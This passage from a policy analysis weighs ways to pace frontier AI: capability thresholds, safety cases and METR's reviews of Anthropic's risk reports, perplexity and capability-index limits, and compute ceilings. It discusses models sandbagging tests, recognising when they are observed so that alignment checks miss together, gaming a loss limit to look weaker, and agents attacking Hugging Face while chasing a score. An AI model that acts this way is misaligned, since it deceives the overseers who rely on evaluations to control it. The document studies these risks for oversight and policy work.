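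METR nonetheless accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, based on evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such evidence is good enough for judging a model that is already out, but a rule for deciding whether to release a new model can't use it, because it arrives only after release.

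To enforce a rule that restricts training, officials would have to act even earlier. Many tests are uninformative until a model has learned to follow instructions, and by then the developer has finished the pretraining run that the rule might have blocked. Officials would therefore have to rely on a forecast of what the run will produce.

### What a failed test shows

A model that fails a test of a dangerous task may still be able to do it, because it may have lacked the right prompt or software, or failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the limitations of its August report, Anthropic warns that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they may change suddenly as they grow.

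How reassuring a failure should be depends on how often the test misses an ability that is there. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model has the dangerous ability, and *m* the chance that the test misses it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has the ability despite failing is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 20% and *m* is 30%, both invented for illustration, the result is about 7%. That may be acceptable for a model that might help someone write spam, but it is very high for one that might escape its developer's control.

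A capability threshold rule has to assign the burden of proof. If development stops only when testers prove that a model has the ability, the developer can continue when the results are uncertain. If development stops unless testers can rule the ability out, a shortage of hard tests could halt work on a harmless model. METR's finding that the July models had "plausibly" crossed a threshold would stop development under the second version but not the first. With the tests available in late 2026, this choice probably matters more than exactly where the threshold is set.

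### Recognising a safeguard that works

Once a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends on the safeguards. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report shows how a developer can argue that they are adequate. Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if one of several kinds of misalignment existed. From these and other claims, Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is low.

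Anthropic bases its claim about unnoticed misalignment on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training it deliberately designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained the models in question, and direct tests of their alignment. It rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining them this way is valid if the four can't all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time, and the initial chance of misalignment is 20%. If the misses are independent, four clean results bring the chance down to 0.2%. If a single cause, such as a model that can detect when it is being observed, makes all four miss together, the chance falls only to 7%.

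METR's October review is the best outside evidence on whether an argument of this kind can support a threshold rule. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, though only as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

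METR's reviewers were reassured chiefly by the model's lack of dangerous abilities. This is a problem for capability thresholds, which let a developer go past a dangerous ability because its safeguards are good. If Anthropic submitted the same argument for a much stronger model, it could no longer rely on the lack of dangerous abilities that persuaded METR.

A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. A regulator who had approved those classifiers on the first day would have relied on protection that was partly missing for most of a year. A threshold rule therefore needs repeated inspections and a way to withdraw permission, as well as a test when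 the threshold is crossed.

Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most practical problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, no developer could honestly meet the condition for crossing the highest thresholds, and the rule would amount to a moratorium with no foreseeable end. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

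### The judge

METR had narrow access for its October verdict, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. METR had far more access for its November assessment of AI-driven research, which Anthropic heavily redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, but it points to a conflict within pacing itself, since publishing evidence that a company's research is moving dangerously fast could help its rivals move faster.

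METR had access to the redacted evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

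METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes. But it accepted each time that the risk was low or very low, and nobody has yet seen what would happen if it didn't. Gyges' complaint about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator who finds a safeguard inadequate can publish that finding only if the company allows it, and can't stop a training run. Anthropic also included Claude's review of its risk assessment. This review may catch errors of reasoning, but it can hardly count as independent when the assessment is about Claude.

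### The case for thresholds

Thresholds appeal to people who want to slow AI only where it is dangerous. Developers of harmless models lose no time, so patients and customers don't have to wait for their products. Nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive, either. In September, Amodei wrote that capabilities should advance at a pace that gives risk prevention "time to keep up", and a threshold would enforce that pace if it worked. OpenAI adds that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. It said its own stop in September came "at a real competitive cost".

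Companies also have a reason to do safety work early. Suppose the hypothetical developer finishes its third model on day 240, and the model has an ability that requires a safeguard that takes 200 days to build. Under the rule, the developer cannot use the model or train a stronger one until the safeguard is ready.

| What happens | Days the rule holds the developer back | Days the model is in use without a working safeguard |
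| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer starts building the safeguard on day 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It starts on day 240 | 200 | 0 |
| It starts on day 240, and auditors wrongly accept a half-built version on day 270 | 30 | 170 |
| Tests miss the ability until day 360, and only then does the developer start | 200 | 120 |

A developer that prepares in advance saves 200 days compared with one that waits. Under a fixed waiting period or a cap on computing power, the two would lose the same amount of time. But the third row shows that a developer can also save 170 days by persuading the auditors, so the rule rewards good safety work and convincing paperwork almost equally unless auditors can tell them apart.

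### The case against relying on them now

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), an essay for the AI Futures Project, examines rules that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and to halt development if it fails. Westover thinks auditors usually won't be able to judge this, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements about long, confusing documents, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then go on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

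METR's reviews support the first half of this argument, since its evaluators found the evidence inadequate but still had to make a best guess. The prediction about pressure is less certain. A strong liability law would make the stamp less valuable, and Amodei wants companies that comply with AI legislation to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. But liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster so severe that no lawsuit could follow.

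Westover also imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, and argues that setting the pace of AI development by its answers alone would still be a mistake. Thieves could steal the model, or the recipe for it, from a company that had no intention of deploying it. Developers would have a reason to avoid public releases and risky tests, such as hacking evaluations, so people would know less about what AI could do. A promise to stop later is also hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down today makes a visible sacrifice, which helps convince rivals and foreign governments that it is serious. Waiting for a test result before stopping may also leave too little time to negotiate.

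The point about promises applies to every conditional rule, but the point about theft applies less to Amodei's version, which covers training and requires better security as well as better safety.

Westover compares thresholds to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Braking earlier means setting a lower threshold. If danger begins at level *D* on some scale, capability rises by *r* points a year, stopping takes *t* years and measurements may be wrong by *e* points, the threshold should be no higher than *D* − *rt* − *e*. With danger at 100, progress of 20 points a year, half a year to stop and a possible error of 10 points, the limit is 80. If AI research speeds up and progress doubles, it falls to 70. This calculation requires good estimates of all four quantities, and recursive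 self-improvement makes *r* especially hard to predict. A regulator who fully allows for this uncertainty might have to set the threshold below the capability of models already in use.

Westover argues that the Hugging Face attack and the companies' embarrassing security failures are already sufficient evidence against continuing at full speed. Westover would start with restrictions that don't depend on a risk assessment, such as barring the use of models less than six months old in AI research, barring the use of any model made after January 2026, or limiting the compute that companies use for this research. Westover thinks the United States could accept such restrictions because it leads China by several months, and the lead is larger than it seems because much of China's progress draws on American work.

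Westover objects to thresholds as the main way to slow AI development, which leaves a role for risk assessment in deciding how fast to go. Westover also concedes that safety cases could instead hold companies back for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and might let an adversary build it first. In the long run, Westover favors an international ban until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Someone would then have to certify that the science was good enough. A safety case requires the same judgement, but for each model instead of once for the whole field.

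## Measuring capability with a single number

A rule that limits how capable models may become, or how quickly they may improve, needs a scale for measuring capability. The tests behind the companies' own thresholds are poorly suited to this because each covers a narrow skill and soon becomes too easy for the best models. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text and doesn't require such tests. OpenAI had tracked it privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

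### How log-perplexity works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn those probabilities into a score. A tester takes a text that the developer kept out of training and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. The score is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

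log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. Another name for this average is cross-entropy loss, or simply loss. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to that power, here 2.15, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. One divided by 2.15 is 46%, the typical probability the model gave the correct token. This is a geometric mean, so one very low probability reduces it sharply. If the third probability had been 1% instead of 80%, the log-perplexity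 would have been 2.23 and the typical probability 11%.

Good predictions also make text smaller to store. A token to which the model assigned a 50% probability takes one bit, and one to which it assigned 25% takes two. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore describes pretraining as building a "compressor". Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this one process produces, so anyone who wants to follow AI's progress should track how good the compressors are.

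### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out data from its own codebase. The last two columns are calculated from the main figures listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

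| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity | Probability typically given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.69 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.48 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 2.14 | 47% |
| About 0.70 to 0.68 | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki expects | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

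These conversions use the natural logarithm, as Raschka does when explaining OpenAI's chart. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 0.76 would convert to 59% instead of 47%.

A rise from 37% to 47% can separate an early chatbot from a model that solves open problems in mathematics because the gain applies to every token and compounds. Over a typical passage of 20 tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about 100 times the probability that GPT-3.5 does. Moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would multiply that probability by another factor of four.

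Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

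It is disputed whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, along with unused computing power. If so, the drop is mostly a late catch-up and should not be extrapolated. OpenAI's own data fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. But even if a catch-up explains this jump, AI could now be helping to produce the next one.

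The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code without making them better predictors in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested openly published models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and found similar results whichever text was used. This is reassuring about the method, but Ivanov could not run the test on OpenAI's models.

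### The case for using it

Most tests of AI are informative for only a short time. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so a test distinguishes between models only in the middle. Loss can keep improving until a model predicts everything that is predictable, so it remains informative after other scores have stopped changing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss is also cheap to measure, because nobody has to pay experts to attempt the same tasks as the model.

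Officials could also use loss early, because a developer can calculate it at any point in pretraining, before many tests of dangerous abilities become useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A rule based on loss could therefore stop a run before it finished.

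Loss also captures improvements that a measure of compute misses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A fixed limit on compute therefore becomes looser as methods improve, while a fixed limit on loss doesn't, at least for improvements in pretraining. This is why one METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz and speaking personally, considered perplexity a step in a better direction than compute alone, though they doubted it was exactly the right measure.

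### What Pachocki concedes

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they don't reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Comparing losses across companies' models fails partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 250 for each. If one model's tokens average four characters, it has 250 tokens and a loss of 1.0 per token. If the other's average five characters, it has 200 tokens and a loss of 1.25. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization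 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tester can easily correct for such differences by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Training data causes a harder problem. A model trained on a lot of code resembling the test will predict it well, even if it is weak at everything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the datasets differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss on a fixed text. They found that better data had improved efficiency about 12-fold and better methods only 3.7-fold. If frontier models followed the same pattern, much of the progress that a regulator wants to measure would come from changes in training data, which also make the scores hard to compare.

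Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily assemble a shared test for all companies. No one would then need to trust each company's private code, but a company whose training data happened to resemble the test would still have an advantage. Mowshowitz would accept scores that outsiders can't yet compare between companies, because progress within one family of models matters most at first. A rule could build on this by limiting how fast each company lowers its own loss. That would keep the leading company ahead, which the companies behind it would probably resist.

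The second difficulty is that nobody can infer what a model can do from a loss of 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's expectation about 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, which adds to the uncertainty. Some tokens, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, can't be predicted reliably, and nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from them.

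These two gaps worry Larsen and colleagues less, because they want to slow down immediately and don't need to know which future level is dangerous. Someone who would stop only when a danger is close needs to be able to tell from the number when that is.

The last difficulty is that loss doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, including the written reasoning that lets a model work through a problem before it answers. To measure loss, a tester gives the pretrained model some text and records the probability it assigns to the next token. The model doesn't write out any reasoning first, and Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity.

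### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain what was wrong with the measure. Kaplan did both on December 4. Each company measures loss on its own codebase, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of their curves. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a capability index that Anthropic maintains. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives these examples.

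| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores well below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Most of the differences in score come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. The index is Anthropic's own, but the public index it is based on ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order.

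Ivanov offers the best estimate of how much progress in capability loss fails to capture, based on 19 openly published reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the public index from its release date and its loss before later training. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) therefore happened without any improvement in loss. The share may be different at the leading American companies, and it would probably rise if a limit on loss pushed all developers to shift their effort to later training.

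Kaplan thinks this push is itself dangerous. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to the post as quoted in The Rupture Brief. Reinforcement learning rewards a result, and a model can learn to get that result in ways nobody intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were trying to get a better score.

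The strength of this objection depends on how much more reinforcement learning a limit would cause. Companies already have reason to do as much of it as is profitable, so a limit on loss would add only the staff and chips freed from pretraining, though those could be substantial. Larsen and colleagues accept that current pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They conclude that a limit on loss is incomplete but still worth having, because people could add other limits to the standard it would create. Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research from the start. The last measure is currently a poor basis for a legal limit, because METR's estimates of it for Anthropic varied widely.

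### Forty tests on one scale

The public index in these comparisons is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Its designers accept that any single test wears out, and join many tests together so that new ones can take over from old ones. Ho and colleagues give each model one number for its capability, *C*, and each test one number for its difficulty, *D*, and another, *α*, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

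score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, one two units stronger scores 88%, and one a unit weaker scores 27%. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit the real results. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 tests. Not every model has to take every test, because two models that share no test can still be compared through other models that share tests with both. Anthropic's version adds the company's internal tests, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

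The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. GPT-4 scores 126. The highest scores Epoch AI had published by early August 2026 were 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.6 for Claude Opus 5. Each had a margin of error of about three points either way, so nobody could tell which was ahead.

Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A LessWrong commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* divides the trend by company and finds that scores for OpenAI's models began rising faster in 2024, while scores for Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, perhaps because each had learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. If that is right, Anthropic's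 later jump was not a second acceleration on top of the first.

The index and OpenAI's loss also diverge in 2026, when loss began to fall seven times as fast but the index roughly kept to its earlier trend. In December, METR hypothesized that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which loss doesn't measure (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The gap is a serious problem for a regulator, since a speed limit based on OpenAI's loss would have applied from about February, while one based on the index might not have applied at all.

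### The length of a task

METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It fits a curve with the same shape as Epoch AI's, using the logarithm of time in place of difficulty. In the simplest case, a model with a horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h* / (*h* + *t*). A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

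*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that examines every common measure of AI capability, lists a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, from three months later. The time horizon is the easiest of the three measures to explain to a legislator, but it is now the least able to show how capable a frontier model is, because the best models have become too capable for METR's tasks.

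The essay shows that the calculation is sensitive near the top, where every extra six percentage points of tasks completed doubles a model's horizon. Changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeds at all the short tasks it failed *lowers* its horizon by about a quarter, because better results on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, and a steeper curve crosses the halfway mark sooner. A researcher who knows this can allow for it, but a company that lost its licence over such a result would challenge the decision in court.

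### "Twice as capable"

Calling one model twice as capable as another requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero. The kelvin scale has both, while Celsius has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

Log-perplexity has a real zero, but it marks the absence of prediction error rather than of capability. OpenAI's model at 0.76 has a loss 23% lower than GPT-3.5's and gives the right token a 26% higher probability, but neither figure means that the model is a quarter more capable. The essay compares loss to a person's reaction time, which has some connection with intelligence, though reacting twice as fast does not make someone twice as intelligent.

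The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero, so ratios between scores aren't meaningful. Claude Fable 5's score is 29% higher than GPT-4's, but it would be 2.4 times as high if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score. GPT-5's score was 2.7 before Epoch AI rescaled the index to make it 150. Equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability only if we assume a particular curve for converting test scores into capability, and other curves could fit the data about as well.

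The time horizon only partly avoids these problems. Twelve hours is about two and a half times five, but a model with a twelve-hour horizon may not be two and a half times as capable as one with a five-hour horizon. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the three months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have brought a greater advance than the entire history of AI before them. The essay suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so each doubling of the horizon may be an equal step in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise uses the logarithm of the horizon to compare trends. A doubled horizon does mean that a model can do tasks twice as long with the same reliability, which may be close to twice as useful to an employer who pays by the hour.

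A limit on the level of capability can still work despite these problems, because officials only need to know whether a model is above the limit. The measure has to rank models correctly, but the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. Loss doesn't rank models correctly when companies differ in their later training, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 shows. The other two measures mostly do, within their margins of error.

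A limit on the rate of progress is more vulnerable to the choice of unit. Suppose a model has a ten-hour time horizon, which without a rule would double every four months and reach 640 hours after two years. A law allows half the normal progress. If officials count hours, they permit half of the 630-hour gain, and the horizon reaches 325 hours. If they count doublings, they permit three instead of six, and it reaches 80 hours. Both methods halve the rate of progress, but the first permits a horizon about four times as long. The drafters have to choose a unit, and no fact about AI determines which one they should use.

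### When the measure becomes the limit

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. Companies now want high scores, and familiar tricks, such as training on questions like those in the test, make a model look better than it is. A legal ceiling would reverse the incentive, because a company would want its best model to look just weak enough to stay under the limit.

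A capable model can easily be made to score badly on loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it, though the model may be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to notice. If one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in 10²⁰, its loss rises by about 0.23. A model that would otherwise score 0.70 then scores 0.93, which is worse than GPT-4.

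Auditors could catch that trick by looking at which tokens the model predicts badly. Other changes might be honest. A developer might switch from four-character tokens to five-character ones simply because longer tokens take less compute to process, and this would raise a loss of 0.70 to about 0.88. It could also train the model to predict several tokens at once. Or it could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it later, so that the pretrained model would do badly on a test made of code even though the finished model could program just as well. Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. They want competent auditors who can read the training methods and data, and who can briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden.

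Epoch AI's index is harder to manipulate through any one test because it combines forty. But it can be calculated with some results missing, so a company could lower its model's score by skipping the tests the model does best on. It could also limit how much the model reasons. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores vary with how the tests are run, so a law would have to specify the software, the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning allowed. The same applies to the time horizon, and a model could also fail long tasks on purpose.

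A company can also obey a capability limit and still defeat its purpose. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues expect a limit to create a software overhang, as a pause in training runs would, unless it also restricts research into better algorithms.

The measures change over time even if everyone is honest. Because Epoch AI's method estimates the models and tests together, new results can change the score of an unchanged model. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 154.0 in the table that accompanies *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The difference equals more than three weeks of progress at the recent rate, and it could push a model that was legal when its developer trained it over the limit. A legislature could avoid this by fixing one version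 of the index in law, but the best models would eventually score close to 100% on most of its tests. Larsen and colleagues would start with an imperfect standard and amend it as companies find ways around it, so someone would need the authority to change the measure faster than the companies change their models.

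## Limits on computing power

Compute avoids two weaknesses of the capability measures. A developer decides how many chips to use, and for how long, before a training run starts, so officials can estimate the total compute in advance. A model also can't lower that total by failing tests on purpose. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas recommends compute as the initial criterion for "very capable" models because it helps predict their abilities and officials can measure, verify and trace it. Bas concedes that officials would have to update the threshold periodically and might need to add other measures.

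### The thresholds in law

Legislators measure the computing power used in training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that chips perform. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes an early American example, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. Companies had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The requirement covered planned work as well as work in progress, which a rule based on test scores could not easily do.

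| Law | Threshold, in operations | Main duties above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information about new models, report serious safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's |

In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, along with one from Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

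None of these laws stops a company from training a model above the threshold. A developer could use 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times California's figure, as long as it met its legal duties. The thresholds determine which developers must report to the public and the authorities, and any slowdown comes only from the paperwork.

A ceiling would use the same count to forbid larger runs, as some proposed treaties would. The threshold then has to be much more accurate. The Center for Data Innovation warns in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a broad definition of frontier models burdens fairly harmless ones. That mistake takes up some of a developer's staff time under a reporting law, but under a ceiling it prevents the developer from building the harmless model at all.

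### Estimating one run

An official can estimate the size of a run from four numbers:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so utilisation is well below 100%.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, on 20,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. The run uses 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 6 × 10²⁵. It crosses the European threshold on day 15 but would have to continue until day 145 to cross the Californian one.

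A second method needs no information about the chips. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens also takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company's two estimates differ greatly, an official has good reason to ask why.

Neither estimate is exact. With utilisation of 30% instead of 40%, the first total falls to 4.7 × 10²⁵. The number format has a larger effect. If the developer switches from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit numbers, each chip can perform about twice as many operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the 90-day run then totals 1.2 × 10²⁶ and crosses California's threshold, though the model may be no better. An estimate that could be off by a factor of two is tolerable when thresholds are ten times apart, but a developer that wanted to train right up to a legal ceiling would dispute it.

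### How a fixed number ages

Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when a law passes would take 36 times fewer two years later, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. A developer that stayed at a ceiling of 10²⁶ could by then build a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations when the law passed.

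The estimate is based on models released up to November 2025, and the rate may have changed since. The table shows the effect of a slower and a faster rate, both chosen for illustration.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Drift in two years | Compute then needed for what once took 10²⁶ | Time until the ceiling needs a tenfold cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
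| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a legislature would have to cut the figure tenfold about every two years to hold capability constant. It could schedule the cuts in the law, but they would be too slow if progress in algorithms sped up.

Anthropic has provided evidence that the drift is already a problem. On December 4, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little. McCandlish also said that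 relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, a tenfold cut. At a sixfold yearly gain, this makes up for about 15 months of progress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that the threshold could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold.

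These figures are compatible, because McCandlish spoke of "most" models and the largest may well exceed 10²⁶. But if many strong models are below that figure, a threshold set just under the biggest runs will miss them. Sacks' concern about small developers is easier to address in a reporting law, which can exempt companies with little revenue. An exemption from a ceiling would be much harder to justify, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

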